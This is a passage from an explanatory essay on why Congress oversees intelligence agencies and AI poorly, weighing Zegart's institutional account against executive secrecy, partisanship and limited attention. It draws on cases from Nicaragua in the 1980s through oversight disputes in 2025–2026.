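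This much attention has apparently not closed the expertise gap, which suggests that inattention didn't cause it. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, told Transformer that staffers come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. The gap exists partly because lawmakers have had little time to learn about AI. ChatGPT is four years old, while Iowa's representatives have had more than 150 years to learn about farming.

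Voters worried about AI may also reward a member just for taking a firm position, which requires much less study than questioning a company about its test results. The free information that helps a farm-state member is less reliable on AI. Hammond gave the example of Nvidia, which knows a great deal about chips but also sells them, so its views on the rules for chip sales are "obviously prejudiced".

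Zegart's two institutional causes don't apply well to commercial AI either. The House limits terms on its intelligence committee, but not on the commerce and science committees that handle much of AI policy. An AI company with private investors also has little reason to play authorizers off against appropriators. Congress controls such a company mainly through laws and investigations. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) urged lawmakers to investigate with future regulation in mind.

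Fire alarms also work better for AI than for intelligence agencies, because millions of people use the products, researchers can test released models, and rival companies have an incentive to complain. The main exceptions are accidents that companies keep secret and models they haven't released.

When an intelligence agency uses AI in secret, nearly all the old barriers return, including the agency's ability to bypass the intelligence committee and go to the appropriators. Zegart suggested to CTC that software could search images for surface-to-air missile sites, which would free analysts to think about what Kim Jong Un intends. To oversee such a system, a member would also need to ask technical questions about how often it misses a site, what images its makers tested it on and how often analysts overrule it. The wasteful satellite that Rockefeller fought in 2004 had a rising price, but an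 error rate doesn't show up in a budget. The outside researchers who would know how to ask about it have no clearance.

Zegart recognizes part of this problem. She told CTC that giving the government more access to data "requires oversight", especially where the data concern Americans. But she also urges the agencies to adopt more automated analysis. The faster they do, the more the intelligence committees will need to know, which makes her older proposals for Congress more urgent.

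### Rebuilding Congress's own expertise

Congress once had its own technology experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees. Committee leaders requested the studies, and a board of about a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Congress closed it in 1995, during a drive for smaller government led by House Speaker Newt Gingrich.

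The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who has long argued for reviving it, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. That is still tiny by federal standards.

Its closure was part of a longer decline in congressional staff. In an interview with Harvard's Ash Center, Graves said that congressional committees had lost about 38% of their staff since 1989, and support agencies about 40%. The staff of the House science committee fell by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

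Graves blames political incentives. As the population grew and digital media spread, members shifted their staff from policy to communications and helping constituents. Zegart explains weak intelligence oversight in a similar way, but Graves's explanation covers all of Congress. Voters may care a lot about AI but give members no credit for hiring a machine learning expert for a committee. So electoral incentives may help explain the AI gap after all, because they affect whom Congress hires.

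Congress has restored some of the expertise it lost. In 2019 its auditor, the GAO, set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the old office. The team is probably more useful for overseeing commercial AI than secret programs, because intelligence agencies kept the GAO out for so long.

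Several programs also lend technologists to Congress. TechCongress places them in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. Critics say such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships do good on the whole, but asks why Congress relies on outside programs for people it could hire itself.

Fellows are only one of Congress's many sources of technical advice. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists others, including personal and committee staff, support agencies, universities, lobbyists and the National Academies. So Congress has plenty of people willing to explain technology, but too few staff with time to compare the explanations.

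Germany offers some evidence that a permanent office can keep up with new technology. It never closed its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. Transformer doesn't report whether the study improved any law.

Congress could also create a joint committee on AI, with members from both chambers, as it once did for atomic energy. The committee would give members a reason to specialize and companies one place to answer questions. But AI affects banking, schools, medicine and war, so many existing committees would have to give up some of their jurisdiction. The Senate's 73–24 vote against giving the Intelligence Committee power over spending suggests they would resist. The new committee would also lack expertise, as existing ones do, unless it had expert staff.

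Congress has the power to make any of these changes. Kosar says it hasn't made progress because lawmakers don't seem to want to. Voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, and few members care to argue with them.

### Generalists and technologists

Some people doubt that lawmakers need special knowledge of AI. Obernolte, who founded a video game company before entering politics, told Courthouse News that members regularly vote on complicated legal, financial, health and scientific matters. The political scientist Kenneth Lowande gave nuclear power and weapons as an earlier example.

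A good objection to counting engineers in Congress is that nobody expects most members to be doctors before they vote on Medicare. But generalists can handle such subjects because other people do the detailed work. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a health bill will cost, and experienced committee staff know the rules. The comparison therefore supports hiring experts for AI, even if it makes the number of engineers in Congress less important.

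Some oversight also fails without technical help. Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back* cites DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which linked government databases that agencies had deliberately kept apart and copied data out of them. The article argues that anyone can understand a deportation, but an investigator needs technical expertise to work out what DOGE did to those systems.

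Mittelsteadt (2023) accepted in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that AI policy needs some technical expertise, but argued that policy led only by technologists will have blind spots. Zuckerberg's testimony is a fair example of such a blind spot. The objection matters most when Congress decides whom to hire. A machine learning researcher can explain why a model makes mistakes, but a former hospital administrator may be better at predicting whether tired nurses will catch them.

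## Rival explanations and what the evidence says about them

Zegart blames weak oversight mostly on Congress's own rules and incentives. Others who have studied or worked with the intelligence committees blame executive secrecy, fighting between the parties, or an attention span so short that changing committee rules wouldn't help.

### Executive secrecy

A committee can't question officials about a program it has never heard of, however long its members have served. Under President George W. Bush, officials withheld information from Congress about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, the CIA's harsh interrogations and its secret prisons abroad.

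People who blame secrecy also think agencies use it deliberately. Testimony from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that agencies can abuse the "security cloak" to avoid doing what Congress wants. Agencies often reply that Congress leaks, but most leaks come from the executive branch, according to the testimony. The president is also a more important customer for agencies than Congress. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, intelligence chiefs prize the access they get from delivering the President's Daily Brief, and many of their staff have found Congress's requests unwelcome.

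*From consensus to fracture* (Trenta, Fahey and Atkinson, 2026) describes one of the clearest cases, in which the Reagan administration misled the intelligence committees about Nicaragua. In December 1981 President Reagan approved $19 million to train 500 men to fight the country's left-wing government. CIA Director William Casey told the committees that this was a small operation to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador. Two months later a CIA officer shocked them by admitting that the force had 1,100 men. That summer Casey told colleagues to share no further details. By the spring of 1983 the force, known as the contras, had about 7,000 men.

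Zegart answers the secrecy account mainly with a thought experiment in which a fully briefed Congress still doesn't know what to ask. Nicaragua fits this poorly, because comparing 7,000 fighters with 500 takes no expertise, and information alone may be enough to expose a lie about the size of an army. Iraq fits better, because finding a weak inference in an intelligence report takes time and some knowledge of the subject. The National Interest's *The Importance and Limits of Congressional Oversight* points out that Congress paid very little attention to the agencies' work on Iraq before the 2003 war, then found fault with some of it once the war went badly.

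Zegart also replied that Congress's oversight troubles began before Bush and would outlast him. That is a good answer to anyone who blames Bush alone, but it doesn't clear the executive branch, which was hiding things from Congress long before 2001.

In 2011 Zegart wrote that secrecy makes oversight difficult, while Congress's own weaknesses make it "next to impossible." By 2020 she was giving secrecy more weight. Before that year's presidential election, John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, cut back briefings to Congress on election security. Zegart granted that Congress's demands can burden the agencies, but she told Farrell that briefings are "the heart of intelligence oversight" and that written reports can't replace them, because oversight depends on asking questions and getting answers. If an official can cancel the briefings, even expert members of Congress lose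 the chance to ask those questions.

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 raise a problem her thought experiment leaves out. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and revoked security clearances are leading intelligence officers to stay silent. Representative Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, says analysts now hesitate to write about controversial topics. If he is right, even a Congress that saw every document would read analysis its writers had already softened. Himes is a Democrat criticizing a Republican administration, and part of his evidence is an internal survey that he has read but the public hasn't.

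### Partisanship

According to the partisan explanation, the intelligence committees were once serious and largely bipartisan, but the parties later began using them to fight each other. In 2018 Republicans on the House committee released a memo accusing the FBI of surveillance abuses and planned a wall between the two parties' staff. The committee led impeachment hearings against President Trump in 2019. In 2023 Speaker Kevin McCarthy kept two Democrats, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, off the committee. Such fights give members more reason to consider which party a secret will help than whether a program works.

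Zegart's own interviews contain evidence for this account. In May 2009 Leon Panetta, then CIA director, told her that in 40 years he had "never seen Washington as partisan as it is today." The same month, according to her summary for the Hoover Institution, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi said the only way to change Bush's intelligence policies was to vote Republicans out. The Congressional Research Service describes a school of thought in which bipartisanship is the most important condition for good oversight, ahead of committee powers.

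Partisanship and secrecy are hard to separate because each gives people an excuse for the other. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence Oversight or Forbidden Intrusion* (2018) describes how Representative Devin Nunes, the House committee's Republican chairman, demanded original source documents from the Justice Department and the FBI, which refused with the support of the Director of National Intelligence. The article treats his demands as unprecedented and potentially dangerous, but a supporter of Nunes could describe the refusal as agencies hiding from their overseers.

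The study of the Reagan years suggests that partisanship can also make Congress oversee more. Trenta and colleagues argue that members of the intelligence committees tend to defer to the agencies, while backbenchers, meaning members outside the relevant committees, gain attention by taking strong positions. When a secret operation becomes public, backbenchers can pull the committees toward confrontation.

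To test this, they collected 3,694 speeches in Congress that mentioned Nicaragua and used a word list to score how positive or negative each one was. Early in 1982, after Casey's closed briefing, speeches by intelligence committee members scored 0.43 points more positive than those by other members, after adjusting for party and other committee seats. *Newsweek* exposed the operation that November. The gap disappeared in the weeks around the story and returned late in 1983, when the administration was negotiating with Congress.

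The pattern fits their theory, but the statistical evidence is weak. The *Newsweek* result comes from only 168 speeches, and scores based on a word list don't show whether a harsh speech condemned the CIA or the Nicaraguan government. Over the whole period, the average gap was 0.09 points, and party and committee membership together explained about 0.5 percent of the variation in scores.

The documents they gathered are more convincing. In December 1982 Representative Tom Harkin, who was not on the intelligence committee, proposed banning money for military activity against Nicaragua. Edward Boland, the committee's Democratic chairman, thought Congress should leave such matters to members who knew the facts. He offered a milder ban on spending money to overthrow Nicaragua's government, and it passed 411–0. The following spring 65 liberal Democrats pressed him to hold a public vote on the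 operation, and in May his committee voted to cut off the money.

Zegart uses Harkin, an Iowan, to show that voters make their representatives learn about farming. But no Iowa industry needed him to study the contras. His example suggests that members sometimes pursue intelligence issues out of conviction, or because a fight with the president brings attention. It also shows how much members depend on leaks, since his amendment came a month after the *Newsweek* story.

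The evidence that partisanship ruined the Senate committee is mixed. In the master's thesis *Crossing the Rubicon*, Corey (2014) examined fourteen national security measures from the 1970s onward and found modest increases in partisan membership and divided votes. But in the committee's open hearings on cyber issues from 2003 to 2013, Corey found that members mostly worked well across party lines. The complexity of the subject was a bigger obstacle than party, which supports Zegart. The thesis predates the fights over Trump and Russia, though, so it doesn't measure their effect.

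In 2011 Zegart expected a change of party to make little difference to oversight, but she later worried more about partisanship. In 2022 she told Farrell that partisan oversight undermines trust, which she called the most important ingredient for intelligence in a democracy. She hoped Mike Turner, the Republican in line to chair the House committee, would keep his promise to reduce the rancor. Speaker Mike Johnson removed Turner as chairman in January 2025.

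Her emphasis on reelection can explain some of this, since members who want to be reelected will attack an agency if doing so pleases their voters. But her original argument predicts neglect, so it doesn't by itself explain why members sometimes fight over intelligence in public.

### A Congress that pays attention to nothing for long

A writer in The National Interest who dealt with both committees for three decades makes a more pessimistic argument. Congress is "not disposed to pay good, sustained, careful attention to just about anything," because members are busy, distracted and more interested in politics than in detail. Merging committees would help somewhat by sparing senior officials from repeating the same testimony during a crisis, but it wouldn't make members study a program before it failed.

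The writer also expects less of oversight than Zegart does. Members of Congress can represent the public and make sure that secret activities respect its values, but they are unlikely to make agencies run better, because agency managers know more about the work and are generally just as motivated.

The historical record gives this account some support. An observer quoted by the Congressional Research Service described oversight as usually rather half-hearted, with bursts of energy after a "shock." He counted five shocks: the domestic spying revealed in the 1970s, the Iran-Contra scandal, the exposure of the CIA traitor Aldrich Ames, the September 11 attacks and the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons.

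Zegart would accept much of this, but her hearing counts are evidence against the claim that Congress neglects all areas equally. General distraction can't explain why other committees held so many more hearings than the intelligence committees, although many of the other committees' hearings may have been shallow.

A committee's structure can also help keep members interested, at least in some subjects. The Congressional Research Service notes that many people considered the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy one of the most powerful in Congress. It could send bills to the floor of both chambers, and its members developed expertise. Congress abolished it in 1977, partly because it was shaping atomic policy while overseeing the agency that carried it out. Nuclear weapons would have attracted ambitious members under almost any rules, so structure alone doesn't explain the committee's success.

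War on the Rocks, a national security website, takes a position between these two. It accepts that partisanship and lack of time have weakened oversight, but puts equal blame on Congress's failure to invest in oversight, a problem it considers much easier to fix.

### What happened after the Senate dropped its term limits

The Senate's decision to end term limits for its intelligence committee from 2005 should be the best test of Zegart's argument, because the House kept its limits. The change let experienced senators stay. Dianne Feinstein and Ron Wyden joined the committee in 2001, and the old eight-year limit would have forced both out in 2009. Instead, Feinstein became chair that year and led the committee's long investigation of CIA interrogation, which produced a public summary in 2014.

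It is hard to say how much of this the rule change caused. Another Democrat could have led the same investigation, and Republicans on the committee published a dissent, so party mattered too. Zegart's figures on length of service stop in 2008, only three years after the change.

Any improvement could also have come from other changes the Senate made in the same 2004 resolution. According to the Congressional Research Service, the resolution cut the committee from 17 members to 15, limited the majority party to a one-seat advantage, created an oversight subcommittee and funded a staff member to represent each senator. Under the resolution, a third of the committee's members should also not have served on it in the previous Congress, which works against long tenure.

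It isn't clear whether the House limit still applies. The House adopts new rules every two years and has done so twice since 2022, when Zegart complained to Farrell about the limit.

Since 2011 a few members have had the intelligence background that Zegart found rare. Will Hurd and Abigail Spanberger, both former CIA officers, served on the House committee. Such members should be better at recognizing an evasive answer, but nobody has measured whether committees ask better questions with them present. Hurd left Congress after four years on the committee and Spanberger after two, so neither reached the eight-year limit on committee service. Their careers fit Zegart's view that oversight work does little to keep politicians in Congress, though members leave for many reasons.

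### Two inquiries into Russian interference

The Senate committee's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election is the hardest case for Zegart's explanation to account for. She told Farrell in 2020 that it was "widely regarded as an example of successful oversight" and recommended its open hearings and five reports to anyone who wanted to understand the process. Yet the senators had no more power over the intelligence budget than before, and most of them had never worked in intelligence.

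The committee probably had better incentives than usual to investigate Russian interference. Voters already knew about the interference and cared about it. Companies such as Facebook and Twitter held much of the evidence, and the main culprit was a foreign government. Investigating Russia is also politically easier than investigating the CIA, so a good inquiry into Russia doesn't prove that the committee can investigate the CIA well.

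The House committee investigated the same interference, but its inquiry broke down in a partisan fight. Both committees dealt with the same president and agencies, and neither controlled the budget. Secrecy, budget power and public indifference therefore can't easily explain why their results differed so much.

Partisanship, the obvious explanation, doesn't account for why the senators resisted it. Unlike their House counterparts, they had no term limits and six years between elections. Their committee also had different leaders and a majority kept narrower by rule. One inquiry in each chamber is too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

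### Control of the money

The budget powers had not moved by late 2022, as Zegart told Farrell. The Congressional Research Service describes several attempts to move or share them. In 2007 the Senate's intelligence and appropriations committees agreed to let their staff attend each other's intelligence hearings, an arrangement that Senator Bond called "weak." Senators Russ Feingold, John McCain and Richard Burr later proposed giving the Intelligence Committee the power to appropriate money. The Senate sent their resolution to another committee, which took no action.

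This is what Zegart predicted, and turf is a good explanation for it. But opponents also had arguments on the merits. Many intelligence systems support troops in combat, so splitting their funding from the defense budget could cause problems, and two sets of committees can check each other. Congress has never tried the reform, so its repeated failure to pass is not evidence of whether it would work.

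Congress has had more success when a reform didn't take power from one of its own committees. Its 2010 intelligence authorization act required agencies to report unexpected cost increases in major purchases, and strengthened the rules for telling the committees when the executive branch chose not to brief all their members. It also put inspectors general in the NSA and three other defense intelligence agencies. The GAO gained less, because when the Director of National Intelligence told agencies in 2011 to cooperate with it, he excepted matters concerning "intelligence capabilities and activities", which could cover most of what an auditor would want to see.

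### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026), says the Republican-run Congress gave the intelligence agencies little scrutiny during the first two years of Trump's second term. Congress had much it could have examined. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, cut her office's staff by about 40%. The administration forced out hundreds of officers across the agencies, including at least two analysts involved in an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela. After Gabbard's office revoked the clearances of current and former officials, intelligence sharing with Congress broke down.

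Term limits for intelligence committee members can't explain the Senate's silence, because the Senate no longer has them. Party loyalty can't fully explain it either, because a Republican-led Senate committee investigated Russian interference during Trump's first term. The breakdown in information sharing may account for some of the difference, but the firings and staff cuts were public. The remaining explanations are the political risk of challenging the president, which may have grown, and the choices of individual committee leaders. Reuters doesn't give a count of closed hearings, so there may also have been more oversight than outsiders could see.

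Democrats won both chambers in November, and The Straits Times reports that Himes plans to investigate the firings, contractors and covert operations abroad. A burst of hearings in 2027 would show that control of Congress matters a great deal, which would count against Zegart's claim that oversight problems have little to do with which party is in charge. It would refute her claim only if the attention lasted and extended to routine programs that don't embarrass anyone.

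Voters may have given the new majority a reason to try. Curlee notes in *After Good Faith* (2026) that nearly three in four voters called the war with Iran a major factor in their choice. Zegart argued that voters care little about foreign policy, but they can notice a war that raises oil prices much more easily than a badly run intelligence program.

A surveillance program will test the incoming Democratic majority's independence from the intelligence agencies. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that some Democrats want to use the annual defense bill to extend a warrantless surveillance program that expired in June, even though the new majority would probably reform it. Partisanship can't explain why Democrats would help a Republican administration extend the program. They may believe it keeps the country safe, or they may trust the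 agencies too much, which the House's term limits were supposed to prevent.
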